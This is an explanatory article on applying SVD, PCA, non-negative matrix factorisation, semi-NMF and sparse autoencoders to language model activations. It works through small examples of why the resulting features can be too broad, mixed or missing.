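# Matrix decomposition of language model representations and how fine its features are

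## Activations, features and what "coarse" means

Matrix decomposition methods rewrite a large table of numbers as a combination of simpler patterns. Researchers apply them to the numbers a language model computes while it processes text, hoping that each pattern will stand for something a person can name, such as Monday or legal prose. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, one of the oldest of these methods, to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places his study among the forerunners of the present field. Researchers still disagree about how specific the patterns are, for example whether a decomposition can isolate Monday or only something vaguer that includes it.

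### From text to a table of numbers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a long stack of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP layer, which works on each token's vector by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector as a running total. A layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Writing h for the vector as it enters a block, and leaving out some rescaling, the block does this:

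h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream is the running total of a token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. After the last block, the model converts this total into a prediction of the next token. It is a vector of a few hundred numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

Inside the MLP layer, a weight matrix turns the incoming vector into a longer one, typically four times as long. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately (the classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and a second matrix brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons. Each neuron in effect adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,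 Part 2*).

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are a natural set of axes for that layer. The residual stream has no such axes, because the model would behave identically if the whole space were rotated and every weight matrix connected to it were rotated to match. There is therefore no reason for any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything in particular, and finding concepts there requires some way of choosing directions.

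Researchers run a lot of text through the model and record the vector at one chosen place for every token. With n tokens and vectors of length d, these activations form the matrix to be decomposed, H, which has d rows and n columns, one column per token. H has no labels, so nothing marks a column as coming from a sentence about Monday. Shuffling the columns would not change the directions that PCA finds, though each column still reflects its token's context because attention has already mixed in information from other tokens. The choice of text also affects which features a method finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a method trained on general web-style text generally had no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while the same method trained on chat transcripts did.

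Sharkey and colleagues describe the rest of the method as applying PCA, singular value decomposition or non-negative matrix factorisation to the recorded activations, in the hope that structure in the activations mirrors structure in the computation. They note that these were no longer the main methods for language models when they wrote. More recently, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-running aim of decomposing models completely and towards nearer-term safety work.

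### Why researchers stopped reading neurons one by one

Some neurons in a language model respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The activity of such a neuron is weak evidence of what the model is processing, and changing its value risks disturbing several unrelated behaviours.

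A neuron may be polysemantic because the model has more concepts than neurons and has to share neurons among them, but Bricken and colleagues give an example with a different cause. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The model therefore predicts text better when the neuron responds to both A and B, although with only one neuron it cannot be spreading concepts over overlapping combinations of neurons.

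In late 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one open model that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main role. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in another open model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had a single or clearly dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

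Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The older work mostly looked at which inputs activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and find that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the fourth Gospel. The two questions look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" both times. I would not read the 1% as the share of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron could add unrelated concepts on different inputs without ever adding two at once.

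Readable neurons also don't guarantee a short description of what the model is doing. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold its loss within that same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

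This raises the baseline for matrix decomposition. Each neuron is already a direction in the MLP layer's space and can be identified without any search, so decomposing that layer is worthwhile only if it does better than the neurons. In the residual stream, the problem of choosing directions remains regardless of what is true about neurons.

### Concepts as directions, and superposition

Most of this work is based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. With word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though gender were a fixed displacement that applies to different words. If a concept has a direction φ, the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation h, and adding a positive multiple of φ to h strengthens it.

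The evidence does not support the strong form of the claim, that every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples in which a model spreads a concept over several interacting dimensions or represents it nonlinearly, and they regard the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution, in a point that applies to every method in this area, that a direction that changes how a model behaves may be only part of the model's representation of the concept, and that the model may represent the concept elsewhere too.

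A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more if small overlaps are acceptable. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use such overlapping directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that when directions overlap, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. If each concept is rare, few occur on the same token, so this noise seldom does much harm, and a nonlinear function can filter some of it out. The paper's small artificial networks do store concepts this way when the training data are sparse enough.

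Large language models may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis. Superposition would be expected to produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it, as the on-off neuron shows. Cammarata goes further and argues that the classic evidence from image models was misread. On this view, the late layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early work, were illegible because of ordinary design problems. Cammarata reports that after architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This is a strong result about one image model, but it does not show how many directions a language model's residual stream holds.

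### Sparse autoencoders and labelled examples

Superposition would be awkward for the classical decompositions, which cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard response. It is a small network trained on recorded activations. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, ĥ = W_out z + b_out, where the columns of W_out are the directions. Training minimises the average of

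‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

over many tokens. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features in use, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token, and λ sets the balance. (Each direction usually has its length fixed at one. Otherwise the network could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions, lowering the penalty without becoming any sparser.) Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They point out that the decoder's side of this is an ordinary linear matrix factorisation. An SAE therefore differs from the older methods mainly in the number of directions it allows and in asking for sparsity. Its advantage over plain neurons is now less clear than it once looked, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits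 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide.

All these methods are unsupervised. They use only activations, and a person has to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Supervised methods start with a chosen concept and labelled examples. To find a direction for Monday, for example, a researcher collects activations from text about Monday and from text about other days, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues report that where labels exist, supervised methods often beat SAEs both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. The main reason to use unsupervised methods is that they can find concepts nobody has thought to label, which supervised methods cannot.

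Probes can also be used to check decompositions. If a probe can detect Monday in the activations but a decomposition finds no feature for it, the information was there and the decomposition failed to isolate it. If the probe fails too, the model may not have made the distinction at that layer. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### What it means for a feature to be too coarse

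People who complain that a method's features are "too coarse" can mean quite different things, and each needs its own test.

Sometimes a feature covers a broad category, such as every day of the week, when one wanted a feature for Monday alone. A person could correctly label it "day of the week" without noticing a problem. One can detect the breadth by checking whether the feature responds differently to close neighbours such as Monday and Tuesday. This breadth can come from the model itself. Among the image networks that Cammarata trained at different sizes, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

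A feature can also mix unrelated concepts, like the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To detect this, one has to look at everything that activates the feature, including text unrelated to its label, because comparing Monday with Tuesday would not reveal it. The line between a mixed feature and a broad one is blurry, because it depends on what one counts as a single concept. Tigges and colleagues observe that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once one understands the computation they serve.

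A method may also return too few features for each concept to have its own. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five input features in two dimensions. When the inputs were dense, meaning that most were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important features a direction each, at right angles, and did not represent the other three. PCA would do something similar. Each of the two directions is specific to one feature, so inspecting them would not reveal that the other three are missing. To notice, someone would have to start from a list of all five features and look for each one.

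So a method can do well on one count and badly on another, and adding more features does not by itself fix this. Barez and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature that responds to "bank" in both its financial and geographical senses. With a larger dictionary, the feature may split into "investment bank" and "river bank", as one would hope. But the larger dictionary may instead produce a feature that detects the token "bank" wherever it occurs, which is narrower but does not separate the two senses.

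## How SVD, PCA and NMF split a matrix of activations

Singular value decomposition, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation all approximate the activation matrix H by a product of two other matrices:

H ≈ FA

F has d rows, as H does, and k columns, and each column is a factor, meaning a direction in activation space. A has k rows and one column per token, and it holds the amounts. For token j the approximation is

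hⱼ ≈ a₁ⱼf₁ + a₂ⱼf₂ + … + aₖⱼfₖ

so every activation becomes a weighted sum of the same k directions. The usual measure of fit is the squared error ‖H − FA‖², which adds up the squared differences over all entries of the matrix.

Squared error alone does not determine the individual factors. Replacing f₁ and f₂ with their sum and difference, and adjusting the amounts to compensate, gives exactly the same product. More generally, any invertible k × k matrix Q turns F and A into FQ and Q⁻¹A, which fit equally well. The error depends only on the subspace that the factors span, so a further constraint is needed to pick out particular directions within it. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, therefore write several methods as this minimisation under different constraints.

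| Method | Constraint on the factors | Constraint on the amounts | Orthogonal factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | Unit length, at right angles to one another | Rows of A at right angles to one another | Yes |
| PCA | As for SVD, after subtracting the mean activation | As for SVD | Yes |
| K-means clustering | None | Each token uses one factor, with amount 1 | Generally not |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Generally not |
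| Semi-NMF | None | No negative entries | Generally not |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually unit length | An encoder computes them; most are zero | Generally not |

SVD and PCA return orthogonal vectors, but NMF factors are generally not orthogonal, and two of them can point in quite similar directions. Orthogonality alone, which some accounts list as PCA's only constraint, would still allow the whole set of factors to rotate within its subspace. The condition on the amounts removes this freedom. Independent component analysis fits the same template, with statistical independence as its constraint.

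The three methods give different answers even on a small example. Suppose activations have three coordinates, "dog" tokens have activation (1, 1, 0), "cat" tokens have (1, 0, 1), and the text contains equal numbers of each. The first coordinate is active for both animals, the second only for dogs, and the third only for cats.

### Singular value decomposition

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition

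H = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors uᵢ are directions in activation space, and the vectors vᵢ have one entry per token. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another. The singular values σᵢ are positive and in decreasing order. The factor matrix F is U, and the matrix of amounts A is ΣVᵀ.

We can build the decomposition one direction at a time. The vector u₁ is the unit vector that maximizes the sum of the squared projections (u₁ᵀhⱼ)² over all the activations, and that maximum is σ₁². The vector u₂ does the same among directions at right angles to u₁, and so on until nothing is left. Equivalently, the uᵢ are eigenvectors of the d × d matrix HHᵀ (vectors that it only stretches), and the σᵢ² are the factors by which it stretches them.

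Keeping the first k terms of the sum gives a simplified matrix Hₖ. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other matrix built from k factors comes closer to H in squared error. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values, σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …. Valle-Lisboa and Mizraji, in *The uncovering of hidden structures by Latent Semantic Analysis*, note that Schmidt proved the result before Eckart and Young. The theorem guarantees the accuracy of the reconstruction as a whole, and any other basis for the same k-dimensional subspace would reconstruct H equally well.

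For the dog and cat tokens, each pair of one dog and one cat contributes

HHᵀ = [2 1 1; 1 1 0; 1 0 1]

where semicolons separate the rows. Multiplying this matrix by (2, 1, 1) gives (6, 3, 3), so (2, 1, 1)/√6 is a singular vector with a squared singular value of 3 per pair. Multiplying it by (0, 1, −1) gives the same vector back, so (0, 1, −1)/√2 is another, with a value of 1. The activations then become

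dog ≈ 1.22 u₁ + 0.71 u₂

cat ≈ 1.22 u₁ − 0.71 u₂

Both tokens have the same amount of u₁, a shared "animal" direction. The other direction, u₂, is the contrast dog minus cat, so neither direction represents "dog" or "cat" alone. Keeping only u₁ turns both tokens into (1, 0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 per token, or 1 per pair, which matches the theorem.

SVD has practical advantages that the other methods lack. Langville, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that two different SVD algorithms give the same answer up to rounding, and that someone who has computed 100 factors already has the best approximation for every smaller number of factors. The sign of each pair of singular vectors is still arbitrary, and directions with equal singular values can rotate freely. The paper works mainly with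 tables of word counts, where every entry is zero or positive. The singular vectors nevertheless have entries of both signs, so a document becomes an amount of one factor minus an amount of another. Langville, Meyer and colleagues conclude that the mixed signs rule out interpretation, which seems too strong, since "dog minus cat" is readable as a contrast, though not as a single concept.

SVD can separate concepts that do not overlap at all. Valle-Lisboa and Mizraji took 25 titles of scientific articles on three topics (Brownian motion, allosteric proteins and neural networks) and deleted the words the topics shared. Each topic then had its own singular vector, with entries of one sign for that topic's documents and zeros for the rest. But these vectors ranked first, second and fifth by singular value, so someone who kept only the top three because there were three topics would have lost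 Brownian motion completely.

### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the mean activation from every column and then applies SVD (Gillis, 2014, *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*). After centring, the variance along a direction is the sum of the squared projections onto it, divided by the number of tokens. The components are therefore the directions in which activations differ most. SVD without centring measures distance from the origin instead, so its first direction can capture something that all the tokens have in common.

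The mean activation in the example is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) for dogs and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for cats, which lie on a single line, so PCA returns only the contrast (0, 1, −1)/√2. The animal direction disappears because every token has the same amount of it. If half of the tokens came from unrelated text with the activation (0, 0, 0), PCA would return the animal direction first and the contrast second.

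Changing the ratio of dog to cat tokens in the text can also change an SVD direction, even if the model represents dogs the same way. With three dog tokens for every cat token, u₁ moves from a multiple of (1, 0.5, 0.5) to roughly a multiple of (1, 0.82, 0.18), which is close to the dog activation but still includes some of the cat activation. PCA returns the same contrast as before, since the centred activations still lie on the same line.

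### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF minimises the same squared error but allows no negative numbers in F or A, so factors can only add to an activation and cannot cancel each other. Paatero and Tapper introduced the method in 1994, and Lee and Seung popularised it in 1999 by applying it to photographs of faces. Gillis illustrates their result with 2,429 small grey images and 49 factors, some of which are recognisable as eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. PCA builds faces by adding and subtracting patterns that spread over the whole image, which are harder to interpret.

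NMF's nonnegativity constraint also tends to produce factors with many exact zeros. Gillis explains that at a solution, each entry must either be zero or have a value where a small change no longer reduces the error, and many entries end up at zero. This sparsity is a side effect, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, ordinary NMF does not explicitly encourage sparse features.

No formula gives the best F and A. The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody has an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. If one holds F fixed, though, finding the best A is easy, and the reverse is also true, so most algorithms alternate between the two. Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analyse what became the standard updates:

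A ← A ∘ (FᵀH) / (FᵀFA)

F ← F ∘ (HAᵀ) / (FAAᵀ)

Here ∘ and / mean entry-by-entry multiplication and division. In the update for A, FᵀH measures how well each factor matches each real activation, and FᵀFA measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. Each amount is multiplied by the ratio of the first to the second, so it grows if the factor matches the real activation better and shrinks if it matches the reconstruction better. The ratio is never negative, so the amounts stay non-negative.

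Suppose the current factors are (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 1), and a dog token uses 0.5 of each. The factors' dot products with the token's real activation, (1, 1, 0), are 2 and 1.5, and their dot products with its reconstruction are both 2.125. The ratios are 0.94 and 0.71, and multiplying the old amounts by them gives new amounts of 0.47 and 0.35. The token now uses more of the first factor, which is closer to its real activation, than of the second, and its squared error has fallen from 0.63 to 0.50. The next update adjusts the factors in the same way.

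Lee and Seung proved that neither update can increase the error. But because the updates multiply entries, an entry that becomes zero stays at zero, even if raising it would reduce the error. Gillis notes that the updates may therefore stop short of a local optimum (a solution that no small change can improve), contrary to Lee and Seung's conclusion that repeating them leads to at least a local optimum. Langville and colleagues describe the effect on text, where a topic can lose words during fitting but never regain them. A simple fix is to reset such entries to a small positive number.

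Even an algorithm without this defect can be expected to find only a local optimum, and which one it finds depends on where it starts. Random starting matrices are common, and Gillis also lists cluster centres, columns of the data, and the non-negative parts of singular vectors. Langville and colleagues report that users often run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error, but this takes too much computation for large matrices. They add that the same algorithm with slightly different settings may return different factors, so a reader who sees one set of NMF factors doesn't know whether another run would have produced the same ones.

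The user must also choose k in advance. Gillis calls this choice tricky and mentions three common approaches: trying several values, looking for the point where the singular values of the data drop off, and asking someone who knows the subject. But the singular values can be uninformative. When Valle-Lisboa and Mizraji shuffled the words of their 25 titles among the documents 19 times, which destroyed the three topics, the profile of singular values hardly changed.

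For the dog and cat tokens, the choice of k changes what the factors represent:

- With k = 2, the optimal factors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), up to their order and length. NMF recovers dog and cat exactly, each dog token uses only the dog factor, and the answer is the same whatever the proportions of dogs and cats.
- With k = 1, the best factor is a multiple of (2, 1, 1), the animal direction. Gillis notes that, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the first singular vector of non-negative data can be taken to have no negative entries, and so the best single factor is the same for NMF as for SVD.
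- With k = 3, several solutions fit perfectly. One consists of the three coordinate axes, so that a dog token is one part "animal" and one part "dog only". Another keeps the dog and cat factors and adds a third that no token uses. Squared error gives no reason to prefer either.

The dog and cat factors share the first coordinate and are 60 degrees apart, so SVD, whose factors must be orthogonal, cannot return this pair. The animal factor from k = 1 is absent from the solution for k = 2. Increasing k therefore replaces the factors in NMF, whereas in SVD it keeps the existing factors and adds new ones. A broad factor from NMF may mean only that k was too small.

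### When NMF has a single answer

More than one pair of NMF factors can reach the lowest possible error. Gillis gives a matrix whose four columns are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If the columns are documents and the rows are words, one exact factorisation has three topics of two words each, and the fourth document is an equal mixture of all three. Another has three topics of one word each, and each of the first three documents covers two topics. Someone reading the topics would describe the collection quite differently depending on the factorisation.

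Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe the factorisation geometrically. The non-negative combinations of k factors fill a cone with its tip at the origin. This cone must contain every data point, because the amounts are non-negative, and it must lie inside the region where all coordinates are zero or positive, because the factors are non-negative. The factorisation is unique, apart from the order and length of the factors, when only one cone with k edges fits between the data and the boundary of that region.

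In the dog and cat example only one cone fits, because the dog activation has a zero in the third coordinate and the cat activation has a zero in the second, so a wider cone would include negative values. If we raise those zeros to 0.5, the activations become (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 1). These two vectors are valid factors, but so are (1, 1.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1.5). With the wider pair, a dog token is two thirds of the first factor plus one third of the second, and the fit is still perfect. Donoho and Stodden show more generally that data with every value strictly above zero have many factorisations.

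They prove uniqueness for collections of images that satisfy three conditions:

1. Every image is a sum of non-negative parts, in non-negative amounts.
2. Each part, in each of its positions, has a pixel that is on only when that part is present in that position. This is their separability condition.
3. The collection contains every combination of parts and positions.

NMF must then recover the true parts if it is given the right number of factors. They tested this on 256 synthetic pictures of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The algorithm recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. The pictures also had a torso that never changed, which breaks the conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several limb factors. Something similar could happen with a component that a language model adds to all its activations.

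Barez and colleagues summarise separability differently, as the requirement that each feature appear in at least one sufficiently pure example. This is also a common use of the word, but the requirement is not enough to make the factors unique. The raised example contains only pure dog and pure cat tokens, and it still has many factorisations. Pure examples do, however, let an algorithm look for the factors among the data. One such algorithm, which Gillis describes, repeatedly picks the longest column of the matrix and removes everything in its direction from the remaining columns. It is fast, and it finds the factors when the examples are truly pure.

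Language model activations probably do not meet either version of the condition. The activation for "Monday" probably also reflects its part of speech, its position in the sentence and the subject of the passage, so a token that expresses only one concept is hard to find. No text contains every combination of concepts. The uniqueness theorem shows that NMF can recover true parts in favourable cases, but it does not guarantee that the factors of a particular activation matrix are the ones the model uses.

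### Semi-NMF for activations with negative entries

Plain NMF cannot reproduce negative numbers, and most activations contain them. Residual stream entries can be positive or negative, and although ReLU makes MLP neurons non-negative, many newer models use activation functions that allow some negative values. One solution is to change the model. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models to have positive embeddings so that they could apply NMF, but the factors then describe the altered models. Another is to transform the activations first, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the activations' structure.

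Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan introduced in 2010, requires only the amounts in A to be non-negative and lets the factors in F contain any numbers. A factor can therefore raise some coordinates and lower others, but a token can't have a negative amount of it. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose it for MLP neurons because it accepts mixed signs and still describes each activation as a sum of parts.

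The algorithm again alternates between two steps. With A fixed, there is nothing to restrict F, so ordinary least squares gives the best factors directly:

F = HAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

With F fixed, a multiplicative update keeps A non-negative. Since FᵀH and FᵀF may now have negative entries, the update first splits each into a positive part and a negative part, M = M⁺ − M⁻, where both parts contain only non-negative numbers:

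A ← A ∘ √[ ((FᵀH)⁺ + (FᵀF)⁻A) / ((FᵀH)⁻ + (FᵀF)⁺A) ]

The terms that raise the amount are in the numerator, and those that lower it are in the denominator. Shafran and colleagues add a step that keeps only the largest few per cent of the entries in each factor, by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. This limits each factor to a small group of neurons, which semi-NMF alone would not ensure.

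Dropping the constraint on F makes the uniqueness problem worse. Donoho and Stodden observe that non-negative amounts alone never determine the factors, because any cone that contains the data fits inside a larger one. In the original example, semi-NMF with k = 2 could return dog and cat, but (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2) fit just as well. These are "twice dog minus cat" and "twice cat minus dog", and a dog token is two thirds of the first plus one third of the second. The factors themselves now contrast dog with cat, whereas SVD produced that contrast through negative amounts.

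A preference for small amounts can settle the matter. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes a version that does this. This framework uses semi-NMF with a penalty on the amounts like the one in a sparse autoencoder, and finds the amounts for a new activation h by minimising

‖h − Fa‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

If all factors have length one, representing a dog token takes a total amount of 1.41 with the dog and cat factors and 2.45 with the exaggerated pair. Among solutions that fit perfectly, the penalty therefore favours the dog and cat factors. This happens because the example contains tokens that are purely dog or purely cat. If every token were a mixture, the penalty might favour factors for the common mixtures.

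### How a factor gets a name

A factor from a table of word counts is easy to name because its entries are weights on words. Langville and colleagues describe a factor from a collection of medical abstracts that a reader might call "heart" from its highest-weighted terms. The entries of an activation factor are weights on neurons or on arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher has to connect the factor to text in some other way.

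The most common way to interpret a factor is to read the texts that activate it most strongly. Each row of A lists the amounts of one factor over all the tokens, so sorting the row finds these texts. Shafran and colleagues gave such passages to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to describe the pattern. It labeled one factor from Meta's Llama 3.1 "the word 'resonate'" and another, active on passages about enacting curfews and implementing frameworks, "implementing / establishing". The second label is much broader than the first, although both factors came from the same method.

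Interpreting an SVD or PCA factor requires reading both its most positive and its most negative texts. The top texts for the contrast (0, 1, −1)/√2 would all be about dogs, so someone who read only those would call it a dog feature and miss that the most negative texts are about cats. Poché and colleagues list the five words that activate a factor most and, where negative values occur, the five that activate it least. They also try a method in which a language model proposes concepts and writes sentences for each, and a factor takes the label of the concept whose sentences activate it most. This method can only assign labels from the proposed list, so a factor for something unexpected would get the nearest available label.

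When factors are not orthogonal, how specific a factor looks also depends on how one measures activation. In the NMF solution with k = 2, a cat token contains none of the dog factor. But the cosine similarity between the cat activation and the dog factor is 0.5, because both include the shared coordinate. Cosine similarity here runs from 1 for the same direction to 0 for directions at right angles. The dog factor therefore looks specific to dogs when measured by the amount of it in each token, but partly responsive to cats when measured by cosine similarity. Shafran and colleagues label factors using these amounts but use cosine similarity to test whether a factor responds to new sentences, so a low score in such a test doesn't necessarily mean that the factorisation mixed two concepts.

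Researchers can also label a factor using the model's output vocabulary. They multiply the factor by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, which gives a ranked list of the tokens the factor would make more likely if it reached the output unchanged. If the factor is made of MLP neurons, they first multiply it by the layer's output matrix to convert it into a residual stream direction.

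This list shows the tokens that a factor makes more likely, and these can differ from the text on which it is most active. For example, a factor that is active on the word "Monday" might raise the score of "morning". The list is less reliable for early layers, because many later layers transform the factor before it reaches the output. Reversing the factor's sign gives the tokens it makes less likely. For a factor that represents a contrast, such as dog minus cat, these are as informative as the tokens it promotes.

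## What the mathematics implies about detail

The constraints and the squared error limit which directions a method can return, so part of the question about coarseness can be answered before reading any factor's texts. People who expect SVD and PCA to be coarse point to the small number of components, the right angles between them, the ranking by variance, and the ambiguity when singular values are equal. Each argument assumes something about how the model stores concepts.

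### More concepts than dimensions

The residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that is still a common test case, has 768 dimensions, so PCA can return at most 768 components for it, however much text is used. SAE dictionaries for models of this size hold tens of thousands of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream of a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. If even a small share of these features represent separate concepts, most concepts cannot have their own PCA component.

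Suppose GPT-2 Small had 30,000 concept directions, each of length one, and only 768 orthogonal components to represent them. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between any one concept and all the components add up to 1. Over all the concepts they add up to 30,000, or about 39 per component. A component that matched one concept exactly would get 1 from that concept and, on average, the other 38 from thousands of concepts that each overlap with it slightly. Rotating the components would not help, because every orthogonal basis has the same average. The overlap does less damage if only a few concepts are active on each token, because an absent concept adds nothing to a component's value.

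The argument depends on the model having more concepts than dimensions. A large dictionary is weak evidence of that, because researchers choose an SAE's size before training it, and Barez and colleagues list dead and duplicate features among the known failures of SAEs. The limit of 768 also matters little to someone who reads only the first 50 components, and if those are coarse, the limit is not the cause.

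### Related concepts point in similar directions

Barez and colleagues object that PCA forces its directions to be orthogonal, while features in practice "correlate or partially overlap". Overlap and correlation are separate problems. Features overlap when their directions are close together, as those for Monday and Tuesday may be. Two concepts can correlate, meaning they tend to occur on the same tokens, even if the model stores them at right angles.

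Suppose that each day of the week has a direction of length one, that any two days have a cosine of 0.5, and that the days are equally common and never share a token. No orthogonal set can match all seven directions exactly, but the closest one has a vector for each day, with a cosine of 0.89 with that day and 0.18 with each of the others. The vector for Monday would be a decent Monday feature. With more overlap, such as a cosine of 0.9 between days, the two figures would be 0.63 and 0.32, and the vectors would be much less specific.

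SVD does not return this closest set. For m equally common directions with a cosine of c between every pair, the squared singular values are proportional to

1 + (m − 1)c, once, and 1 − c, repeated m − 1 times.

With seven days and c = 0.5, these are 4 and 0.5. As in the dog and cat example, the first singular vector is the average, which responds equally to all seven days, and the other six are contrasts among the days. The first component is "day of the week" because SVD's first component is the direction with the largest sum of squares, and the average has eight times as much as any contrast. Orthogonality alone doesn't explain this result, since the closest orthogonal set spans the same seven dimensions and would reconstruct the activations just as well.

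PCA can mix correlated concepts even when the model stores them at right angles. If two such concepts are equally common and equally strong, any tendency to occur together makes PCA return their sum and their difference, so each component mixes both concepts equally. No method could separate the concepts from the activations alone if they always occurred together at the same strength, but PCA mixes them even when many tokens contain only one.

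### Rare concepts have little variance

PCA ranks directions by variance, which depends on how often a concept occurs as well as on how strong it is. Suppose a concept has strength a on a fraction p of the tokens and is absent from the rest, and suppose its direction is perpendicular to everything else. The average amount is pa and the average squared amount is pa². The variance is the second minus the square of the first:

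pa² − p²a² = p(1 − p)a²

| Share of tokens, p | Strength, a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 12.7 | 0.16 |

A concept that appears on one token in five has about 18 times the variance of a concept that appears on one token in a thousand, even if the rarer concept is three times as strong. The rarer concept would need to be almost 13 times as strong to have the same variance. At a given strength, concepts that appear on half of the tokens have the most variance.

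This favours broad categories, because a category is at least as common as any of its members. If each of the seven days occurs on a thousandth of the tokens with strength 3, and the cosine between days is again 0.5, the shared "day of the week" direction has a variance of about 0.036, while each contrast among the days has a variance of 0.0045. A common grammatical category could easily have a larger variance than either.

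Barez and colleagues make the related criticism that much of the information people want depends on context, so variance over the whole distribution doesn't capture it. For example, a direction that separates plaintiffs from defendants might have a value of +1 for half of the tokens in legal text, −1 for the other half, and 0 everywhere else. If legal text made up a hundredth of the corpus, the direction's variance would be 1 within legal text but 0.01 overall. Running PCA on legal text alone would rank the direction much higher, which is a practical remedy for anyone who knows in advance which kind of text matters.

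A model can make considerable use of a concept that has low variance. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, have most of their effect on the rest of the network when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron can therefore affect the network more on a few per cent of tokens than on all the others.

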